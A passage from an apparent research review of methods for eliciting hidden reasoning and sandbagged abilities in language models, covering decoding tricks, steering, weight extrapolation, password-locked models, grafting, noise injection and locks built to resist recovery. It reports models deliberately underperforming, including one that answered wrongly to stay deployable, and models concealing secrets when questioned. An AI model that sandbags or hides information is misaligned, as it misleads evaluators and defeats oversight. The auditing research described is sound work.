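UNLOCK intervenes in the middle of a model's computation. An experimenter can also change the first words of the answer, the rule that samples the tokens, the probabilities it samples from, or the model's weights. Some of these methods use only the model itself, so any ability they bring out must already have been there. Others use a second model or train on correct answers, so it is harder to tell where the gain comes from.

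### First words

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can hide reasoning that the model would have written after a different first token. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models questions with no instruction to reason. They took the ten most probable first tokens and let the model continue greedily from each. In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60. When it started from the tenth most probable token, it worked out the full price, subtracted the discount on eight glasses and reached the correct answer, $64.

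Their method, CoT decoding, chooses among the ten answers by the model's confidence, which is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens. For Kylar's glasses, the confidence was 0.994 for the worked solution and 0.029 for the greedy answer. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident of the ten paths contained written steps.

CoT decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's GSM8K score from 34.8% to 63.2%. The instruction-tuned version scored 67.8%, so CoT decoding closed 86% of the gap without labels or a second model. The Mistral-7B base model improved from 9.9% to 25.1%.

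Ordinary random sampling did not find these answers. Mistral-7B scored between 4.9% and 7.5% with three common sampling rules, less than with greedy decoding, and 12.9% with a majority vote over ten samples. The model is so likely to answer immediately that random samples rarely begin any other way. Wang and Zhou also found fewer reasoning paths on complex synthetic tasks, where they think worked examples in a prompt teach the model a method rather than just bring out one it already has.

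An even simpler intervention is to write the first word of the model's response. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually starts its responses with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with the same word raised its score to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain from training. That percentage is imprecise, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and repeated runs of the base model without a forced opening ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

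### Sampling whole answers by their probability

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, change the sampling rule for the entire answer. If a model assigns probability p(x) to a complete answer x, their method, power sampling, aims to draw answers in proportion to

p(x)^α

with α set to 4. This makes likely answers likelier still. It resembles lowering the temperature, a standard setting that favours the more probable tokens, but temperature acts on one token at a time and ignores what comes later.

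Suppose opening A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks A 40% of the time. With α at 2, power sampling gives A's solution a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B's three solutions a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it picks A 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature by the same factor instead squares the total probability of each opening, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so A's share falls to 31%. Power sampling can therefore favor an opening that leads to one strong solution over one that leads to many weak ones.

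Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program drafts a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or discards the rewrite using a rule that favours more probable text. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The method needs no labels or second model, but on typical MATH500 answers it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

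On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training. But lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, or 67% of the gain, so most of the improvement did not require power sampling.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues got much smaller gains from power sampling. On MATH-500, it added 2.4 to 3.5 points to the scores of three base models, 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling or clearly beat greedy decoding, and it raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

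The starting points explain part of this difference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had already lowered the temperature to 0.6 in their ordinary sampling. If Karan and Du's low-temperature score is used as the locked condition, their method recovers 61% of the remaining gap, not 87%. The AIME test may also have put the sampler at a disadvantage. It allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens but kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each block was 512 tokens long. Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more rewrites.

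Later work has tried to make the sampler faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates rewrites at the few points where the model is uncertain rather than at random places, because raising probabilities to a power changes the model's choices mainly at those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) processes many candidate answers in parallel and matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. Its four benchmarks include MATH500 and GSM8K but not AIME, so its results do not settle whether power sampling works on harder problems.

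### Output probabilities

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, change these scores with a method they call ThinkLogit. It runs three models side by side: the large target, a small reasoning model, and the small model's twin from before its reasoning training. At each token, it computes

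ℓ_new = ℓ_target + α(ℓ_reasoner − ℓ_twin)

where ℓ stands for a model's logits and α for the strength, normally 1. At that strength, the formula multiplies the target's probability for each token by the ratio of the reasoner's probability to the twin's, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the target gives "So" a probability of 20% and "Wait" 1%. The reasoner and its twin both give "So" 20%, but the reasoner gives "Wait" 20% and the twin 1%. The ratio of the reasoner's probability to the twin's is therefore 1 for "So" and 20 for "Wait", and multiplying the target's probabilities by these ratios makes the two words equally likely. Whatever the two small models have in common cancels out, so only the changes from reasoning training affect the target.

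Their main target was Qwen2.5-32B. The reasoner was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on 800,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from China. In the table, AMC23 is a set of 40 American math competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Target alone (%) | Reasoner alone (%) | Target with ThinkLogit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
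| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| AMC23 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 |
| MATH500, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 |
| Average | 32.3 | 32.5 | 40.2 |

The AIME 2025 result is poor evidence of a hidden ability in the target, because the combination barely beats the small reasoner alone. The GPQA Diamond result is better evidence, because the reasoner scores eight points below the target but its guidance still raises the target's score by almost five. The knowledge behind that gain probably came from the target.

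ThinkLogit closes 32% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fully trained reasoning model of the target's size that averages 57.2%. A variant whose small reasoner is trained further on correct and incorrect answers from both models averages 41.7%. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues report that this variant closes 77% of the gap to s1.1-32B, another trained model. However, the five scores they list for s1.1-32B average 50.5%, not the 44.5% they print, which lowers the share to about 52%.

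ThinkLogit needs only the target's logits, not its weights or internal activations. In tests, it slowed generation by about a quarter. The models normally have to share a token vocabulary, though matching similar tokens allows some transfer between model families. With the same Qwen reasoner, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct went from 53.8% to 55.8% on AMC23, a gain of less than one problem out of 40.

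Zhang, Lu and colleagues intervened more selectively. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its reinforcement-trained version and compared the two models' most probable next tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy on the 120 AIME problems reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Average response length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

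The trained model contributed the choice of token as well as the choice of when to intervene. With the same "Alright" opening and the same intervention rule, the program reached only 14.7% when it used the base model's own most probable token. The method also requires a trained model of the same size, so it helps to locate the effect of training but cannot replace training.

### Activations and "wait" tokens

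Reasoning models often write "wait" before they check their work, so researchers have tried inserting the word themselves. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, combine this with amplified activations. They collected 160 pairs of answers to MATH questions. Each pair had a long, correct answer that included self-checking and a short, wrong answer that did not. They fed both kinds to a base model and identified the individual activations that differed most between them. More than half were in the last layer.

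In both base and reasoning models, the most strongly affected activation jumped after "wait" and then faded. The method imitates this pattern. When a sentence contains at least five digits, the program starts the next sentence with "wait" and multiplies 150 selected activations by

1 + α(a − b · log(t + c))

where t counts tokens since "wait" and α is 4. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted values are a = 0.17, b = 0.033 and c = −0.997. The multiplier is about 2.4 on the first token, 1.4 on the tenth and 1.1 on the hundredth. After each inserted "wait", the program leaves the next four sentences alone, so that the model does not check itself endlessly.

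The MATH500 scores show what each part contributes:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| "Wait" only | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Constant amplification only | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| "Wait" with constant amplification | 66.4 | 62.6 |
| "Wait" with fading amplification | 72.0 | 76.0 |

On its own, "wait" lowered both models' accuracy, although it raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with signs of self-checking from 10.2% to 47.8%. The full method raised that share about as much, to 49.4%, but improved accuracy. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered 14 more questions correctly out of 500. On AMC23, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 57.5%, or five more problems out of 40.

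Forced checking did even more damage on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues inserted "Wait" where the base model had just finished a formula and begun a new heading, and its AIME score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%. Their trained model uses "Wait" about six times per answer without such harm, presumably because it has learned when a check is needed. In successful answers that included tokens from the trained model, opening and pause words such as "Wait" made up only 2.1% of the changes, while three quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

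### Steering vectors trained on correct answers

A steering direction can also be trained. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) freeze a model's weights and add one vector to the activations at each layer. They then train only these vectors, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems. In a model with eight billion parameters, the vectors contain about 130,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the total. They report that this method matches the accuracy of training all the model's weights with reinforcement learning.

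*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports detailed scores for two models on six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME, AMC23 and MATH500. The table gives the averages.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, ordinary sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Unmodified, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
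| Trained vectors | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors recover about 95% of the gain from full training, whether the gain is measured from the greedy or the sampled score. For the Llama model, switching from sampling to greedy decoding produces two thirds of the gain without any training.

Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at single layers to find out what the vectors do. A vector at Qwen2.5-Math-7B's last layer raised the model's average to 29.4%, mainly by making it more likely to open with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector, produced about three quarters of that improvement. This was a gain of 10 to 11 points, roughly a third of the gain from full training. The word "Alright" had a similar effect in Qwen3-4B.

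Like UNLOCK's directions, these vectors are too small to hold much mathematics. But they provide less direct evidence of a dormant ability than CoT decoding does, because their training used thousands of attempts that a program had marked right or wrong.

Vectors trained in one model sometimes helped a close relative of the same size without translation. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the Qwen2.5-7B base model 74% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. But in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which differs from the base model only in training, the same vectors lowered the score by 34% as much as that model's own vectors raised it.

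Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, adjust each activation separately instead of using the same vector for every token. Using 2,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had sorted, they trained a small classifier to predict whether an activation came from an answer with written steps or from a direct answer. While the base model answers, their program shifts its activations towards what the classifier classifies as reasoning, with a penalty for moving them too far from their original values.

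On GSM8K, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 11.3% to 18.2%, while the best of five simpler steering methods reached 16.8%. CoT decoding had raised Mistral-7B to 25.1% from a similar starting point, without a classifier or labelled examples. The comparison is inexact because the prompts differ slightly and CoT decoding chooses among ten answers, but it suggests that changing the first word of the answer can recover more reasoning than elaborate control of activations.

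### Weights

Hopkins, Khullar and Roger (2026), in *Overthinking*, use reasoning itself to expose hidden information. They start with an instruct model, which answers directly, and a reasoning model that developers made from it by further training. If θ_instruct and θ_reasoning are the two sets of weights, the new model has weights

θ_new = θ_instruct + α(θ_reasoning − θ_instruct)

The formula gives the instruct model at α = 0 and the reasoning model at α = 1. Above 1, it continues past the reasoning model in the same direction, so a weight of 0.50 that reasoning training raised to 0.52 becomes 0.54 at α = 2. The best-performing versions make smaller changes in the layers where changes would disturb the output most.

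The method requires the weights of both models but no examples of the hidden information. Hopkins, Khullar and Roger tested it on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, in four situations involving a secret. In the first, developers had trained the model to give clues about the word "gold" without ever saying it. In the second, the model had learned to follow encoded instructions without admitting that they existed. In the third, the model assumed that the user was female but denied it when asked. In the fourth, the prompt contained the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and they tested whether the model would admit to using it.

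In nine of ten cases, disclosure peaked at a strength (α) above 1. The 8B model revealed "gold" in 3.1% of attempts at α = 1 and in 25.5% at α = 2. The 32B model never disclosed its encoded instructions at α = 1 but did so in 18.8% of attempts at α = 2.5. Many disclosures, including 52.7% of the 8B model's disclosures of "gold", appeared only in the model's reasoning, so an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed them.

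Random changes of the same size did not increase disclosure of "gold" or of the encoded instructions, which suggests that the direction of reasoning training mattered for those secrets. In the other two situations, large random changes worked about as well or better. In one example from the gold test, the model considered "money", "bullion" and "coins" before it reached the California Gold Rush. A model that had never learned the secret might also have guessed "gold" from its own clues. Random changes do not control for this because they don't make a model guess at greater length.

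Output quality fell as the strength α rose. Hopkins, Khullar and Roger place the useful range at roughly 1.3 to 2.5. In that range, the 8B model with the hidden belief sometimes confused itself with the user and described itself as a woman. At α = 3 and above, all the models occasionally reasoned in Chinese about English prompts, as steered Qwen models had done in other studies. At α = 4, the text broke down into repeated words. An auditor can tolerate this damage, because one clear disclosure may be enough to start an investigation. But the method would be a destructive way to restore usable reasoning, since the model it damages already reasons well at α = 1.

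### Common ground and disagreements

The methods bring in different amounts of outside information, and the less a method brings in, the more strongly a gain supports the claim that the ability was dormant.

| Method | What it changes | Other models it uses | Needs answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT decoding | First token | None | No |
| Power sampling | Choice among whole answers | None | No |
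| ThinkLogit | Logits after the first 100 tokens | Small reasoning model and its twin | No |
| "Wait" with amplification | 150 activations and inserted words | Two models that write example answers | Yes |
| Trained vectors | One vector per layer | None | Yes |
| Overthinking | Weights | Reasoning version of the same model | No |

In nearly all of these methods, a small intervention changes the rest of the answer. The target model still writes most or all of the text, and one opening word can account for a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the interventions are unlikely to supply the mathematics. The right point to intervene varies with the method. CoT decoding depends entirely on the first token, while ThinkLogit performed worst when it acted from the first token on, because the target began to repeat itself. ThinkLogit therefore starts only after the first 100 tokens.

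The studies disagree most about how well the unmodified model reasons. Three of them tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500:

| Study and starting condition | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 74.8 | 25.2 |
| Karan and Du, low temperature | 69.0 | 74.8 | 5.8 |
| Sinii and colleagues (2026), greedy decoding | 52.2 | 79.8 | 27.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, no intervention | 68.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 |

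The final scores are within five points of each other, but the starting scores differ by as much as 19 points. Much or little of the same model's ability can therefore appear hidden, depending on how the researchers sampled from it, worded the prompt and extracted the answer. To isolate what a new method recovers, an experimenter should first try simple changes, such as a lower temperature or a different opening word, and then measure the method's gain over the best of those results.

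## Models locked on purpose and what recovers their abilities

When an intervention raises an ordinary model's score from 10% to 60%, researchers can't tell how much ability is still hidden. The model might be able to reach 90%, or 60% might be its limit. Researchers avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to solve problems only under a condition they control, check that it still solves them under that condition, and then try to recover the ability when the condition is absent. The score under the condition is the reference for gap recovered, and it avoids the doubts about using a CoT score or a post-trained model's score.

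Natural examples are also scarce. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) knew of only a few cases where testers had failed to bring out an ability that a model had, so they created their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

### Building a password lock

A password lock comes from training on two kinds of example. If x is a problem, they are

x → weak answer

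password + x + password → strong answer

For mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues took weak answers from Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at the MATH benchmark, and strong answers from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that they had trained further on the task. To make the locked model, they started with the same DeepSeek model and trained it to imitate both. With the password, it solved problems about as well as the strong model. Without the password, it made real but usually wrong attempts like those of Pythia-1B, so a tester would have seen no refusal and no sign of a lock.

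They also locked models that write code, explain faults in code and answer MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. They used separate sets of problems to lock the models, recover the abilities and measure the result. The demonstrations for recovery came from sources such as GPT-4, because an auditor would not have the strong model's own answers.

### Recovery by further training

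Fine-tuning on correct answers quickly undid these locks. In tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice test MMLU needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not help. An auditor whose best examples are worse than what the model can do when unlocked would therefore underestimate its hidden ability. This will happen more often as models become more capable than the people who write the examples.

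Fine-tuning could also undo locks on groups of problems that were missing from its examples. In one experiment, each group of problems had its own password. Training on 512 demonstrations from one group usually raised scores on the others about as much as training on a mix of all groups, although the benefit varied between MMLU subjects. These locks were weaker than single-password locks, since models scored higher without the password and lower with it. Training on problems from a field the lock did not cover helped much less.

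An auditor without demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, a program kept the best 64, the model trained on those, and the cycle repeated 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code. It worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely produced a correct answer to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to produce random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The method needs the locked model to succeed occasionally, so it becomes less reliable as the lock becomes more complete.

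### Setting a coordinate instead of adding a vector

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities, but steering did not. On code generation, their hardest test, only fine-tuning worked, and they recommended fine-tuning as the standard method. Their steering was additive, like UNLOCK's, so it shifted the activations along a direction regardless of their starting values.

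Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, reached a different verdict by using the direction in another way. Their method replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t\*v

The unit vector v points from the model's average activation without the password to its average activation with the password. For an activation h, h·v is its coordinate along v, and t\* is the average of that coordinate with the password. Suppose v is (1, 0), h is (−28, 5) and t\* is 68. Subtracting (h·v)v leaves (0, 5), and adding t\*v gives (68, 5). This gives every activation the same coordinate along v and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

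The coordinates −28 and +68 are averages measured in one locked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, without and with the password. Le and colleagues moved the coordinate gradually from −28 to +68 and measured accuracy along the way. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 0.61 of the way, then levelled off. The two values are 96 apart, so the steep rise is at about −28 + 0.61 × 96, or +31.

This explains why setting a direction's coordinate to zero, a common way of removing the direction, often fails. Zero is only 29% of the way from −28 to +68. In this model, zeroing the coordinate recovered 34% of the gap on average, compared with 98% for the full graft.

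A threshold also makes weak steering misleading. Adding 30 to the coordinate would bring the average activation to +2, and the answers would be nearly as bad as before, so an experimenter could easily conclude that the direction was wrong or the ability absent. By the same arithmetic, adding 96 should unlock the model in most cases. Le and colleagues attribute the earlier failure of steering to both its additive form and the choice of layers, but their main comparison has no additive push of the right size, so it cannot separate these causes.

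They tested grafting on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions in grade-school science. Grafting recovered 94 to 101% of the gap in every model, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103%. The table shows the share of the gap recovered for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Coordinate set to zero | Noise in the weights |
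|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 101% | 101% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |

Grafting also worked on two of the Elicitation Game's own password-locked models, recovering 99% and 94%, but only 44% on a third.

The choice of layers made a large difference. Le and colleagues chose five layers to graft one at a time, each time adding the layer that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to those it gave with the password. Grafting at these five layers recovered the whole gap in Llama-3-8B, while grafting at five random layers recovered 74%. Grafting at all of the roughly 23 candidate layers recovered only 45%, apparently because so many edits disturbed the rest of the computation.

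### Why one layer can be enough

The same researchers looked for the reason in a companion study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026). They propose that early layers record in the activations that the answer should be wrong, and that a later layer uses this record when it settles the answer. On this account, a graft fails if it comes too early, because later layers write the record again, or too late, because the answer is already fixed.

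In one locked Llama-3-8B, the recording peaked at layer 15 of 32, and the answer formed around layer 22. A graft at any single layer from 11 to 19 recovered at least 70% of the gap. Across three models locked by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, one graft recovered at least 70% in 28 of 33 cases, and the median recovery was 96%. One of the five failures was a Qwen2.5-7B model in which the recording was still under way at layer 26, after the answer had begun to form at layer 24. In that model, one graft recovered 44% of the gap, and five together recovered 76%.

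The layer with the largest write also predicted fairly well which layer would be best for a graft, with a correlation of 0.84. An experimenter can therefore look for a promising layer before trying any grafts, but has to find UNLOCK's settings by trial and error.

All of these answers were single letters, so each model computed its answer in one pass through its layers. A written solution takes hundreds of tokens, with no single place to intervene. Le and colleagues tested a task closer to this, writing code. Grafting during generation recovered 92 to 105% of the gap in three models specialised for programming, but 39% in Qwen3-4B, a general model. They also used reinforcement learning to lock models that write free text. In three of four such models, no graft recovered the ability while keeping the text fluent. Grafting recovered multiple-choice answers almost completely, but this is weak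 evidence that it would recover hidden step-by-step reasoning.

### Where the honest reference comes from

Grafting needs no labels, as Le and colleagues say, but it does need the model's activations from some questions that it answered honestly. In these experiments, they got those activations by running the model with the password, and an auditor who had the password could use it instead of grafting.

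The required reference can be small and can come from another subject, which makes it easier to obtain. Two pairs of honest and dishonest runs recovered 97% of the gap, and five pairs recovered all of it. A direction estimated from grade-school science also worked on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An auditor who could get a few honest answers to harmless questions could therefore recover roughly 90% of the hidden hazardous knowledge. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, the figure fell to about 28%.

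However, a direction found for one kind of lock did not work on another. The direction for a model prompted to answer badly was nearly at right angles to the direction for a password lock, and grafting along the first direction recovered about 0% of the password-locked ability. An auditor therefore cannot build a convenient lock, find its direction and use it against sandbagging of unknown origin.

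### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in a different part of the model, the attention heads, which are the components in each layer that carry information from one token to another. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), they reported that heads that work together when a model is honest do so less when it sandbags.

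They ran each model on 400 questions, once with an honest prompt, which asked for correct answers, and once with a sandbagging prompt, which asked for bad ones. For every pair of heads, they measured how closely their outputs varied together across questions, and they kept the strongest 25% of these links. They then divided the heads into groups with many links inside each group. The sandbagging prompt reduced the links within groups in all four models and with four grouping methods. The reductions were small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of all possible links, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

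The targets were the heads that lost the most links. Setting their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the ability. A trained version started from zero and used four correct demonstrations to learn a small adjustment for each of these heads. The table shows MMLU accuracy under a prompt to answer badly.

| Intervention | Mistral-24B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
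| None | 24.3 | 27.3 |
| Random heads off | 22.4 | 27.1 |
| Selected heads off | 53.0 | 64.8 |
| Selected heads trained | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 68.1 | 63.6 |
| Noise in the weights | 33.0 | 56.5 |
| Five correct examples in the prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 |

The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters. The last row shows that the simpler methods' results vary by model. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than any other method on Qwen3-32B but made Mistral-24B worse.

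For models with trained locks, Niyigaba and colleagues assumed that the auditor had no password. They obtained a partly honest condition with prefill, which means writing the start of the model's response, in this case a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. This is a practical way to get an honest reference, but on the password-locked models, prefill alone did about as well as the trained heads or better. It brought a locked Mistral base model to 57.0%, compared with 52.3% for the trained heads. On a locked instruct model, prefill reached 50.3% and the trained heads 51.6%. As with dormant reasoning, most of the recovery came from the opening words of the response.

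### Adding noise to the weights

A tester can also make random changes to the weights throughout a model. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that such changes should almost never make an honest model much better. In a sandbagging model, they might damage the tendency to answer badly before they damaged the ability to answer well.

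The researchers added random numbers (noise) to the weights, increasing the noise from zero in a hundred small steps, and repeated the series five times. They divided the best accuracy at any step by the accuracy without noise. This ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models. It ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 for models prompted to sandbag, and was 3.1 and 5.0 for two password-locked models.

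The ratio is a useful warning sign, but it can mislead as a measure of recovery. An honest model that scores 90% cannot have a ratio above 1.11, even if it improves to 100%. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers to four-option questions may score 8%, far below the 25% it would get by guessing. If noise only made it guess, its ratio would be 3.1, although it would have shown no knowledge.

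The result for Mistral Large does not have this weakness, because the problems came from GSM8K and required worked answers. It is also closer to spontaneous sandbagging. The prompt asked for the best possible performance, but one of the files the model read was a developer's note warning that the model would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. The model answered 20 of 30 problems correctly, and its reasoning sometimes explained that it was giving a wrong answer to stay deployable. Two of the noisy versions answered all 30 correctly and did not mention the note.

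Tice and colleagues selected those two from about five hundred, but selection alone is unlikely to explain the result. A model with an independent two-thirds chance of solving each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts. The set of problems is small, though, and it would take a much larger test to show how often noise restores real reasoning.

### Why the same methods look strong and weak

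Noise recovered no more than 3% of the gap in any of Le and colleagues' eleven models, and Niyigaba and colleagues also found it weak against password locks. Tice and colleagues' results differ partly because they report the best of hundreds of attempts, while the other two groups report averages over a few. An auditor may reasonably want the best result, because one success can reveal a hidden ability, but that result is weak evidence of whether the next noisy copy will work.

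The type of lock also matters. In the experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, noise raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27.3% to 56.5% when a prompt caused the sandbagging. The two password-locked Mistral models, whose training had built the behaviour into the weights, scored under 16% with noise. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and family, but a prompted lock may depend on the model following an elaborate instruction, which noise could easily disrupt.

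How well fine-tuning recovers a locked model's abilities depends mostly on the training data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the two password-locked Mistral models and reached only 28.2% and 17.8%, well below what prefill achieved. They used few demonstrations (four in their main experiments), each with a one-letter answer. Four choices among four options contain only eight bits of information. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations for MMLU, so the failure here is expected from their results. It is also consistent with their finding that one long answer can be enough.

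How researchers score the answers can also change the result. Le and colleagues grafted a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter's group had released. When they checked only the most probable answer letter, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%. On the ordinary password locks from the same group, the text stayed coherent. The stricter score is the relevant one for reasoning, which exists only as written text.

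### Locks that resist

Circuit breaking adds a second round of training to a password lock. This training pushes the activations in a wide band of middle layers away from their earlier values when the password is absent, and holds them at those values when it is present. The lock becomes a change to the whole activation, repeated across many layers, rather than to one coordinate that an experimenter can reset.

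Grafting failed on circuit-broken models. Le and colleagues recovered −11% of the gap on their own circuit-broken version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 99% on the plain lock. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. More elaborate fixed edits also failed. One closely reproduced the unlocked activations where it was applied, but the following layers disturbed them again. Tan and colleagues tried single-layer grafts on 15 circuit-broken models, and none worked. The ability was still there, since accuracy with the password stayed within four points of the original model's.

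Other circuit-broken models were easier to unlock. Niyigaba and colleagues brought a base version of Mistral to 60.8% with prefill and 58.4% with fine-tuning. The instruct version reached only 25.4% with prefill and 29.4% with fine-tuning, and the trained attention heads raised it to 39.2%. The same locking method can therefore produce locks of very different strength, so a result on one circuit-broken model may not hold for another.

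Tan and colleagues used a different method to recover the full ability from both kinds of password lock. They stored what the attention heads had computed from the password, then inserted it into runs whose prompts did not contain the password. They prove that this must work, since the model then carries out the same computation as if the password were there. The experiment confirms that the ability survived, but the recovery was expected from the proof.

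They also found that stored computations from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well as those from the right one. By the same proof, typing the wrong password into the prompt should also have worked. The training examples contained either the correct password or none, so they didn't teach the models to reject a similar string. Removing the vertical bars around the password lowered recovery to 60–70%. These locks respond to strings that look like a password, so an auditor could test for them by trying a few.

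Reinforcement learning can also fail to unlock a model that was trained to resist it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models this way. Reinforcement learning did not recover the models' hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly did.

### From trained locks to a model's own sandbagging

A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to unlock than any of these. A password lock follows one simple rule, while a model pursuing a goal could decide whether to hold back based on many features of its situation. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their locking process includes training on strong answers, which keeps the ability easy to recover with a few demonstrations. A model that came to sandbag naturally would not have had this training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study in which one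 team hid sandbagging models and another tried to identify them, gives the same warning about password locks.

In one experiment, the origin of a lock made a modest difference to how much data was needed to remove it. Greenblatt and colleagues taught models with 18 million parameters to apply chains of simple functions to lists of digits. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though a small number of demonstrations was still enough. This is only rough evidence, because the models were very small, their task was a toy one, and they had no goal that the lock served.

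### Evidence of sandbagging in current models

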